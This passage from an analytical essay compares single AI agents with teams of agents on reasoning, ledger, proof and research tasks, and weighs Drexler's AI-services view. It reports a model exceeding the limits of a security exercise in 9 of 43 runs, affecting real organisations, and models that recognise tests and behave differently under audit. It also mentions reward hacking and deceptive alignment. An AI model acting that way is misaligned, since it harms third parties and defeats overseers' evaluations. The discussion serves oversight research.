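Other organisations show signs of the same shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the typical rate for AI-written ones was 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed that gap. Among the heaviest automators ("fleet operators"), human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

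Demirer and colleagues examined whether the extra code became software that people could use. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, to avoid controls who might be using AI privately. Code completion raised the number of commits, or recorded changes, by about 40%. Adding supervised agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding delegated agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

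They explain the loss with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*θ* measures how strongly output depends on the earlier stage, and *σ* measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. Their data fit a *σ* of 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *θ* is 0.5, for example, doubling the code raises output at the next stage by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

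The increase in new apps brought no matching rise in downloads or reviews either, according to *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood's MIT Sloan School of Management report on the study. The study covered four app marketplaces but could not establish whether the new apps were poor or customers hadn't found them yet, and it had little direct evidence on software quality.

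These results support Gwern's economic claim in an uncomfortable way. An agent that writes code ten times faster is worth far less than ten times as much while people still review and release it. Each remaining human step therefore becomes more expensive to keep, and a company has more to gain by handing that step over too. At the company He and colleagues studied, review went this way within months. (It also did so without any single system taking over the whole job, since separate AI reviewers did the reading.)

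### Acting outside the permitted limits

An agent that edits files and runs programs can do things that a completion tool cannot, including things nobody asked for. In one serious case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise whose only aim was to retrieve one protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The conditions were unusual, because the institute had deliberately left internet access on and Anthropic's safeguards for generally available models were off. Anthropic still raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low"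 in its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, citing incidents in security testing.

Newer models also recognise tests more often, which makes it harder to tell whether this behaviour has become rarer. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's own review found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, so the model might keep to its limits less often in ordinary use than in tests.

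### Drexler's reply

Drexler argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on his recent essays, that "agentic" products organise work on tasks and do not pursue goals of their own. Developers train models to perform tasks, and nothing in that training rewards a model for its own survival. A model can reason about goals and behave in a goal-directed way, but he sees this as an ability it applies to a job, and having that ability need not give it any long-term aim. He compares a well-designed AI system to the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon, where some teams propose plans, people in charge choose among them, operational units carry out bounded tasks within a budget, and others monitor the results.

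Drexler's account of AI services largely fits programming agents. A delegated agent receives a written task, submits a change and stops, and the same fixed model then starts on someone else's job. This is also true of longer tasks, because even a week's work has an end. Gwern predicted a move from systems that advise to systems that act, but Drexler's services were always free to act. The arrival of coding agents therefore refutes Karnofsky's default picture of AI much more clearly than it refutes Drexler's.

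But Drexler goes further and writes that bounded tasks "don't engender convergent instrumental goals". The security exercise had a clear end, yet Mythos 5 went beyond its limits in about a fifth of the runs. A model can do that without a lasting goal if it treats a forbidden step as part of its current task. Drexler lists reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developers wanted) and deceptive alignment among the remaining risks, but regards them as engineering and governance problems that capability does not make inevitable. If developers must solve those problems before an agent will keep to its limits, then bounding the task does less to keep the agent within them than he suggests.

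His comparison with institutions also relies on people to judge plans and results. At the company with the productivity target, people still set the tasks, but they commented on only about a fifth of the changes, and some changes reached the product without human approval. Drexler would allow AI reviewers if they are diverse and have reason to find fault. He also expects AI to write code with formal proofs that a simple program can check. The proofs would make up for some of the lost human review, but they cover only the properties that somebody thought to specify.

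## One agent against a team of agents at equal cost

A delegated programming agent works on a whole task alone. Drexler would instead split the task among separate services, while Ngo and Shah doubted that most work divides so easily. Researchers have tested this splitting, called decomposition, by giving the same task to one agent and to a team of agents.

These tests measure how much dividing the work among agents helps or hurts performance, which is the part of capability parity that Drexler's critics disputed most. They can't show whether a system with lasting goals would do better, because every task has an end, which makes the single agents services too by Shah's definition.

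Equal cost is hard to arrange. Five agents that debate a question for three rounds call a model 15 times, while a single agent may call it only once.

### What a message can lose

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect the single agent to do at least as well. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, and *M* the messages that members of a team send one another. The agents write their messages from *C*, so *M* can contain nothing about *Y* that *C* lacks. This is the data processing inequality:

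*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I*(*Y*; *X*) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Suppose a police file shows which of four equally likely suspects committed a crime. That is 2 bits of information. A summary of the file includes only the fact that the culprit is left-handed, which is true of two of the suspects. The summary provides 1 bit, and a detective who sees nothing else can't recover the other bit.

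The same reasoning applies to error rates. A single agent with the full text *C* could write the team's messages *M* itself, then do whatever the team's last agent does with them. So the lowest error rate achievable from *C* is never higher than the lowest achievable from *M*.

This holds for an ideal reader, but real models overlook things in long texts. The inequality also measures only information, not the work needed to use it. A 600-digit number contains all the information about its prime factors, but a message listing them is much more useful. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) similarly argues that a model of limited ability can gain from extra computation on text it already has, and that exchanging messages is one way to do that computation.

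Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on multi-hop questions, which require a chain of facts, such as the founding date of the university a certain novelist attended. They gave each system the same limit on thinking tokens, the words or pieces of words a model writes for itself before it answers. The single agent could use all its tokens on one line of reasoning. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, workers shared the tokens and passed their results along, and a final agent combined them. In the debating team, two agents answered separately and then criticised each other. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

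| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debating team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, no system could reason usefully. From 500 tokens upward, the single agent had the best average and used far fewer tokens than the teams. But its lead over the debating team had almost disappeared by 10,000 tokens, and debate was ahead in some cases. On the harder questions with 5,000 tokens, for example, debate among copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0%. The same model alone scored 41.9%, or 45.5% when told to analyse the question at more length first.

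With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other named things as the single agent's. This breadth sometimes led the team to an answer the single agent had never considered, but more often the team drifted away from the question.

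Tran and Kiela also damaged the text to see what happens when a single agent can't use its context well. The single agent was still ahead when 30% of the tokens were replaced by random ones, but the sequential team was clearly better at 70%. The team never did better than the single agent when the added text was irrelevant sentences on similar topics. The ideal-reader assumption therefore matters, but it took severe damage to reverse the result, and few real documents are that damaged.

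### Debate against a simple vote

Part of the apparent advantage of teams comes from making several attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined a study by Choi and colleagues that covered 14 combinations of model and test. One run of a model averaged 67.0%, and a debate among five copies averaged 71.5%. A majority vote on the five copies' first answers, given before any copy had read another's, averaged 74.7% and used less computation than the debate.

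Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied one rule to nine published studies. A team is credited with a gain only if it outperforms a rival that used at least as much of every resource compared. A gain is ruled out if a rival did at least as well with no more of any resource. Of 516 configurations, teams were not ahead in 356 and were ahead in 51, and the evidence was inconclusive for the other 109. Teams beat a single attempt in 123 pairings, but 53 of those leads disappeared once the single model could give several answers and combine them.

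The size of the deficit depends on the comparison. Teams trailed by 5.1 percentage points on average against repeated sampling, but by only 1.2 points where a study had enforced a common limit on some resource, so the case against teams is weaker when resources are controlled more strictly. The nine studies are also a poor sample of the field, since six of them set out as sceptical audits. The nine include Tran and Kiela's study, so the audit covering them partly repeats evidence from that study.

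The audit includes a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model. On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, debate scored 56.7%, and a vote that used fewer tokens scored 58.1%, a difference well within chance. A second task gave five agents a reason to share information while choosing among four candidates. All of them saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further facts that favoured the right one. The debating agents chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Every agent mentioned all of its private facts in only 6% of cases. A single agent given all the facts scored 92.5% and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

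Stronger models would presumably share their facts more reliably. But the experiment illustrates the data processing argument, because the team could use only what its members passed on.

These results are stronger evidence against conversation between agents than against Drexler's proposal. A vote is a simple collection of services, made up of five separate calls with no access to one another's output, followed by a count. Drexler recommended this kind of independent second opinion, and here it did better than having the agents confer.

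### Work that divides and work that does not

Debates and votes put several agents on the same question, but an orchestrator can also give them different parts of a job. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the results depend on the job. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 260 configurations in all. The first kind of team had an orchestrator, the second let workers talk directly to each other, the third did both, and the fourth kept the workers apart and joined their answers together. The single agent and the teams all had the same tools, instructions and total number of reasoning rounds.

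| Task | Single agent's success | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% with separate workers, −19% with an orchestrator |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The 70% loss is a relative drop in success, from 56.8% to 17.0%. On average, teams made almost no difference (−0.3%), but that average combines very different tasks.

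Records of the agents' work help explain the extremes. In the financial tasks, one worker could read the news about a merger while another went through official filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent did these tasks in turn and ran short of rounds before it got far into any of them. To build a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In the team, the orchestrator assigned one worker to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, which left one worker to do the only useful part.

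Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict when a team helps. It implies that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule is loose, since in office work a team whose agents talked directly to one another outperformed a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The full model accounts for about 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it, and a version that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounts for 36%. The full model is better at ranking the arrangements than at predicting their results, and it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations not used in the fitting.

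Costs were also imperfectly matched. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. The gains on financial tasks are probably too large to be explained by the extra tokens, but the losses on other tasks look worse once those tokens are counted.

Results in programming are mixed. In *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs along with proofs of correctness, which the proof checker Lean verified. A single agent revised its work in response to Lean's error messages. In the team, the software split the proof into smaller goals and sent each to a separate agent.

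| Model | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% |

The single agent had up to 16 fresh attempts of 32 turns each, or 512 turns per problem, while the team could use 1,024. The team lost with three of the four models despite being allowed twice as many turns, though a turn may not cost the same in both systems. On a few much harder programs, such as sorting algorithms, the team kept making progress over hundreds of calls.

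In ordinary business software, one agent succeeded about as often as two. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares a single agent with a pair in which one agent plans and the other executes the plan. With Claude Opus 4.6, the single agent succeeded on 78.7% of tasks and the pair on 78.8%, and the single agent was cheaper.

### Who decides how to split the work

One of the largest gains in these studies came from a team that people had designed for one task. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) first compared a vote among five answers from one model with each of six programs that design teams automatically. The vote usually performed better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics questions, where GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained from working in teams.

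To rule out that the tests were unsuitable, Jwalapuram and colleagues built a task that should favour a team. Each problem contains 30 days of share prices for several companies, along with several investors' trades. The system must work out on which dates each investor could have reached a given profit, and then answer a question such as who could have reached it first. The work on one investor doesn't depend on the work on another.

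In the expert design, one agent reads the problem and lists what it requires. For each investor, another agent extracts the relevant prices and a third does the arithmetic. An ordinary Python program assigns the work and compares the results. GPT-5 solved 57.0% of the problems with voting and 96.5% in this team, at a similar cost. The open model GPT-OSS rose from 26.1% to 36.1%. GPT-4o gained almost nothing because it still made mistakes in finding prices and doing arithmetic when it had only a small part of the problem.

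This is the best evidence here that a collection of small services can far outperform one model working alone. But the two setups differ in several ways. People who understood the task chose how to split it, and the final comparison was handled by exact code, which the single model didn't have. Some of the 39.5 points may come from the code.

The automatic designers had the same opportunity but mostly failed to use it. Their best result on this task was a 6.6-point gain at about five times the cost. One program, AFlow, produced 14 final designs across all the tests, and half of them had a model answer the same question three times and then combined the answers. Drexler treated coordination as one more service, but it worked worst of the services in this study.

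### A million steps without an error

People also supplied the plan in the longest of these experiments. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, the best models almost always failed beyond five or six disks when they had to write out every move.

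Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. The agent received a general strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. It returned the next move and the resulting position, and both went to the next agent. For each move, the system kept sampling answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were more likely to be wrong. The run finished without an error.

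Voting makes this possible because it reduces the error rate very quickly. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one plausible wrong answer, a vote with a required lead of *k* picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If a single answer is wrong once in a thousand times, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues saw, the chance of a perfect run without voting is about e^(−1,049), or effectively zero. Requiring a lead of two votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million and gives a 35% chance of a perfect run. With a lead of three, the error rate is about one in a billion and the chance is 99.9%.

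The formula also requires the agents' mistakes to be independent. In a check on 10,000 moves, two separate runs never got the same move wrong. But in the full run, one move took 18 rounds of voting, so some positions were much harder than others. Correlated failure, the tendency of different AI systems to make the same mistake at the same time, would defeat the method and is also a safety problem.

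The experiment shows that very small services can carry out an extremely long job, but not that they can work out how to do one, because people provided the strategy and decided what counted as a step. It also did not compare a team with a single agent at equal cost. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a single agent that could write and run code would solve the puzzle with a few lines. They chose the puzzle to test reliable execution.

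### Long contexts against handoffs

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, offer a model that accounts for much of this disagreement. A single agent's context grows as it works, which makes its steps less reliable. A team gives each new agent a short context, but it loses some reliability each time one agent passes a summary of its work to the next (the handoff loss). The better arrangement is the one whose losses add up more slowly.

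Let ε(*c*) be the chance of getting a step wrong when the context holds *c* tokens. The log-loss of the step is

*g*(*c*) = −ln(1 − ε(*c*))

For small error rates, the log-loss *g* is almost equal to the error rate. A 1% chance of error, for example, gives a log-loss of 0.01005. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of getting every step right is e^(−*G*), where *G* is the sum of the log-losses over all steps.

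Anchan and Sen's example is an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The task statement takes 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. They assume that *g*(*c*) = 0.002 + 0.000005*c*. At transaction *t* the single agent's context holds 1,000 + 400*t* tokens, so the log-loss of that step is

0.002 + 0.000005 × (1,000 + 400*t*) = 0.007 + 0.002*t*

The total over *L* transactions is 0.007*L* + 0.001*L*(*L* + 1). That is 0.14 + 0.42 = 0.56 for 20 transactions and 0.7 + 10.1 = 10.8 for 100.

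Now let each agent handle five transactions and then write a 300-token summary for the next, with a handoff loss of 0.02. The first agent's log-loss is 5 × 0.007 + 0.002 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 0.065. Each later agent also has the summary in its context, which adds 0.0015 to every step and brings its total to 0.0725. With the handoff loss included, each later agent costs 0.0925. Twenty transactions need three later agents, and 100 need nineteen:

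0.065 + 3 × 0.0925 = 0.3425

0.065 + 19 × 0.0925 = 1.8225

| | 20 transactions | 100 transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | e^(−0.56) = 57% | e^(−10.8) = 0.002% |
| Five transactions per agent | e^(−0.3425) = 71% | e^(−1.8225) = 16% |
| One transaction per agent | e^(−0.5885) = 56% | e^(−3.0285) = 5% |

These parameters are illustrative. Anchan and Sen picked them to be plausible and did not measure them.

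The crossover depth is the number of steps from which the team is more reliable. With one transaction per agent, it is the first whole number above

2(*h* + *λs*) / (*λk*) = 2 × (0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002 = 21.5

where *h* is the handoff loss, *λ* the slope of *g*, *s* the length of the summary and *k* the number of tokens each step adds. So the crossover comes at 22 transactions. For agents that handle five each, the same sums put it at eight. Handing over after every transaction incurs the handoff loss too often, and never handing over lets the context grow too long. On a long ledger the best number of steps per agent is about √(2*h*/(*λk*)), which here is 4.5.

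If a longer context did no harm, *λ* would be zero and every handoff would be a loss with no benefit. Tran and Kiela's theorem describes nearly this situation, and their short questions probably come close to it. The investment problems include long price tables, which the expert design kept away from the agents doing the arithmetic. In the Towers of Hanoi, each agent passed on the exact position of every disk, so the handoff lost almost nothing. The loss had to be that small, because even 0.02 at each of a million handoffs would reduce the chance of success to about e^(−20,000).

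The model can also explain why GPT-4o did not benefit from the expert design. Fresh contexts remove only the errors that long contexts cause, and GPT-4o was already unreliable with short contexts. Anchan and Sen call these placements qualitative because nobody has measured *g* or the handoff loss for most of the systems.

### A measured test

Anchan and Sen measured both quantities for one small open model, gpt-oss-20b. They generated ledgers in which some entries cancelled or released an amount recorded three to twelve entries earlier, identified only by a reference number. An agent had to find the amount in its context or in the previous agent's note. The single agent's error rate per step rose from 2.7% to 71% as its context grew from under 2,000 tokens to over 36,000.

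To estimate the handoff loss, they ran the model through twelve transactions and then had it do the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. They used these measurements to predict how often each system would complete a ledger correctly, and compared the predictions with the results on 100 ledgers of each length. Each agent on the team handled five transactions. The figures leave out percentage fees, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong.

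| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Team, predicted | Team, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The predictions were good, and the team did better than the single agent at every ledger length. It also got 64% of final balances right against 49% for 20 transactions, and 10% against none for 100. At 20 transactions the team wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent, largely because of the notes. At 100 the two wrote about the same amount, but the single agent read ten times as much text because it had to reread its growing context at every step, so the team was cheaper on long ledgers.

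Anchan and Sen never observed the single agent winning, which is half of what the model predicts. The predicted crossover was at 10 transactions, with an uncertainty range from 6 to 27, but the shortest ledgers had 20. They estimated the handoff loss at 0.036, but the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the true loss could be zero. They also settled the details of the analysis after all the runs had finished.

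In an earlier trial with the same model, the failure rate depended heavily on what counted as a mistake. Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before short arithmetic problems. The rate of arithmetic errors barely changed, from 5.5% to 6.0%. But the model had been told to end each reply with a line in a set format, and the share of replies without that line rose from zero to 25.5%. Most of those replies still gave the correct number. The missing line would hardly matter to a person, but services that pass work to one another depend on such details, and a program that needs the line would treat its absence as a failure.

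### Copies of one model in different roles

Most of these teams are one general model given several sets of instructions. They test the division of labour but provide little evidence about the narrowly trained specialists Drexler first had in mind, for which the translation contests are better evidence. Telling a copy of a model that it is an expert may add nothing. Jwalapuram and colleagues tried one of the automatic designs with task-specific experts and again with every agent labelled an assistant. The assistants scored slightly higher, at 54.4% against 53.4%.

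Gloeckle and colleagues did include a real specialist, Goedel Prover, a model trained to write formal proofs. A team combining it with GPT-5 solved 40.7% of the programming problems, compared with 57.7% for a team of only GPT-5 agents. The mixed team could launch four times as many agents, but Goedel Prover is a much smaller model, so this was not a test at equal cost either.

The models are also old by current standards. The strongest models Kim and colleagues tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Tran and Kiela used Gemini 2.5 and weaker open models. All came well before GPT-6 Astra and the other systems that can finish a week of human work. The tests were also all much smaller than the mathematical projects that teams of agents now carry out.

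Newer models will probably move the crossover, though not always in the same direction. If reliability in the ledger example fell only a tenth as fast with context length, a team of five-step agents would overtake the single agent at 44 transactions instead of eight. But a model that handles long contexts better may also write better summaries, which would reduce the handoff loss and let the team overtake at fewer transactions. Nobody has published measurements of both the handoff loss and the decline in reliability with context length for today's best models.

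A single agent can also get most of a team's advantage. In Anchan and Sen's model, an agent that writes a summary, clears its context and continues is mathematically the same as a team. The gain comes from the fresh context, whether a new agent or the old one receives it. A general agent could therefore use the method as easily as a collection of services, so the ledger results don't give either one a lasting lead in capability. They do offer some support for Drexler on safety, because long jobs may go better if the agent stops every few steps to write down everything the next stage needs, and a person or a separate checker can read that note before the work continues.

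## Machine-checked mathematics and AI research: large projects run by teams of agents

Teams of agents now carry out projects far longer than the ledgers in Anchan and Sen's experiment. Some of the largest are formal proofs, in which a computer program checks every part. AI companies also give agents a growing share of AI research, where results are much harder to judge. Comparing the two is a good way to test Ngo's objection that many tasks do not split into separable parts. AI research also tests Drexler's claim that AI can improve AI without a self-improving agent.

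### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Mathematicians had long wanted to formalise the proof, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a multi-year project to do this in Lean, but Anthropic finished first, in September 2026.

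Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a trial that went further than expected. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at the company, wanted only to see whether Claude could make progress on the proof. In 11 days, Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher directed dozens of agents, all running the same internal model.

Their first attempts failed. The agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). They recovered after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had designed for formalising mathematics. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements that should together imply it. Any agent could split a statement, and the others could look up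 which unproved pieces were ready to work on. Each statement and its proof had a separate file that Lean could check independently, so the agents did not have to edit the same files.

A much easier theorem shows how this works. To prove that no fraction has a square equal to 2, an agent could split the job into two statements:

1. If *p*² is even, then *p* is even.
2. If statement 1 is true, then no fraction *p*/*q* has a square equal to 2.

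One agent proves statement 1. Another assumes it and supposes that *p*/*q* is in lowest terms and that *p*² = 2*q*². Then *p*² is even, so *p* is even and equals 2*r* for some whole number *r*. Substituting gives *q*² = 2*r*², so *q* is even too, and *p*/*q* was not in lowest terms. The second agent has used statement 1 twice without reading its proof or waiting for someone to find one. The agents need to share only one exact sentence, so the handoff loses almost nothing that matters.

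The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明* that the agents on the Fermat project took different roles. Some wrote definitions, some proved intermediate results, some used those results to work toward larger theorems, and some fitted the parts together. Prove2Me also kept a description of each theorem in ordinary language so that agents could find and reuse finished work. Code from the failed early attempts makes up only about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

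Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as typed, which may not be the statement its writer meant. Anthropic therefore used a separate program to confirm that its final theorem matched the one in Lean's standard mathematics library. Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran the same kind of comparison, and he reports in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that the proof checks out. He also notes that Anthropic's argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above. Four other mathematicians had already formalised a proof for the smaller odd primes, so the theorem holds for those too. The two groups' work could be combined, although they hadn't planned it, because both had written exact statements that Lean had checked.

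In November, Anthropic repeated the proof without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering the work. The new team had one lead agent and 999 helpers, running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. They received 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones), the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 lemmas from the first proof. The lead divided the work, and the helpers used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. A grading program checked each proof they submitted.

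This run took 28.7 hours. It used a third as many output tokens as the first, and the proof was a seventh as long. Martin calls it a toy experiment, and the comparison does favour the second team, which started with a marked route and some of the lemmas already in hand. The run is still good evidence that a team can coordinate a very large job with general tools. (It needed a lot of hardware. When Anthropic had tried putting 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.)

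### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, such as the set of rotations that leave a square looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups. Scientific American (2015) put the human proof at 10,000 to 15,000 pages, spread across hundreds of journal articles by more than 100 authors.

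Mathematicians divided the classification among themselves with no program to check the parts. *Big mathematics*, by Remmert and Waldecker, presents it as a case for studying the roles of trust and consensus in a collaboration that spanned generations and countries. Someone who relied on a colleague's theorem could hardly recheck every page of its proof. Once Lean has checked a proof, other contributors can use the result without having to trust its author.

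A contributor to a Lean discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) suggested the classification as a standard challenge for AI, because its proof needs much less advanced machinery than that of Fermat's Last Theorem but is far too long for people to formalise.

### What a proof checker does for a team

A project with thousands of parts needs implausibly reliable workers if nobody checks their work, as with the million moves in the Towers of Hanoi. If agents had a 99.9% chance of proving each of 29,500 theorems correctly, they would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting them all right.

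With a checker, a bad proof wastes only time, because the agent can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a theorem takes 1/*p* attempts on average. At *p* = 0.46, an agent fails more than half the time but needs an average of only 2.2 attempts per theorem. The formula assumes that every attempt at every statement has the same chance of success, which is not true when some statements are too hard or false. As a step in a larger proof, an agent might try to prove that if *n*² is divisible by 4, then *n* is too, which is false when *n* is 2. Lean would reject every attempted proof, but the rejections alone would not show that the claim was false.

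Somebody therefore has to choose the right statements, which takes some grasp of the whole argument. Ngo's objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, that understanding an idea is hard to separate from working with it, applies here. In the Fermat project, Wiles and those who later explained his proof had already worked out the argument and published it as a series of lemmas. As Buzzard understands it, the formal proof faithfully follows this early literature and adds nothing to it. The agents still had the large job of breaking the published steps into thousands of smaller ones, but they had an outline to work from.

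The formal proofs refute a strong version of the objection, that workers who each see a small part cannot complete a complex whole. The projects' early failures support a weaker version, because the agents needed something to keep track of the project. A shared record was eventually enough, so no agent had to hold 13 million lines in its context the way Ngo had to hold his impression of Drexler's ideas in mind.

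The formal proof also did not complete everything Buzzard had set out to do. He had promised his funders a document that would let people explore the modern proof, which differs from the one Anthropic formalised. Lean cannot test whether a reader understands an explanation. Buzzard notes that his project received £1 million for five years, and he wonders whether Anthropic spent more in its 11 days.

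Errors are more likely when some of the mathematics skips the proof checker. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released new mathematical results on October 6, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and other work that depended on it, and it revised 14 more. A checker would have rejected the faulty step before other work relied on it.

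### What OpenAI measured

AI research has no equivalent of Lean. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company tracks how often its researchers' coding agents succeed. An AI classifier judges whether the agent completed each task, and the company groups the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person. The figures include only tasks whose real outcome the classifier could find.

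In November OpenAI published a second report with the same main title. It gave these estimates for tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better agents may not account for the whole increase, because researchers also changed what they delegated. Suppose agents can do 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones, and never improve. If 26% of the delegated tasks are routine, the success rate is 0.26 × 60% + 0.74 × 10% = 23%. If researchers then delegate more selectively, so that 72% of the tasks are routine, the rate rises to 46%. A shift that large in seven months is unlikely, and Kinniment and colleagues found that public models were rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research. But nobody can tell from the two percentages alone how much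 of the rise came from each cause.

Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes may also make the agents look more capable than they are. Running a repaired script shows whether the fix worked, but a proposal for a new line of research may take months to judge. The figures therefore probably describe the parts of AI research that are easier to check better than they describe the rest.

The type of task mattered even more than its length. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of those that involved inference code, the software that serves a finished model to its users.

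### Whether checkable parts explain the difference

Agents might simply do best when somebody can check the result. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives this some support. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The Fermat agents' work was extremely well defined, with exact statements as inputs and proofs as outputs.

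Inference code does not fit this explanation well. Programmers can test whether it returns the right answers and measure how fast it runs, yet the agents usually failed at it. I expect a more demanding condition to matter, that a part which passes its own check will also work in the whole.

 

In Lean, a theorem is proved if every file checks. But inference code can return correct answers in a test and still run too slowly under heavy traffic, or take up memory that another program needs. Monitoring a training run has fewer such requirements, since the agent mostly reads measurements and responds when something looks wrong. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

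Research findings often combine badly too. Two changes to a training method might each improve a small model by 2%, but together still improve it by only 2% because they fix the same weakness. They might not help a model a hundred times larger at all. OpenAI's September report similarly states that capabilities advance when all the steps go right together, and that one failure can hold up the entire loop. Choosing changes for an expensive training run therefore requires a view of the whole system, much as Ngo's essay did.

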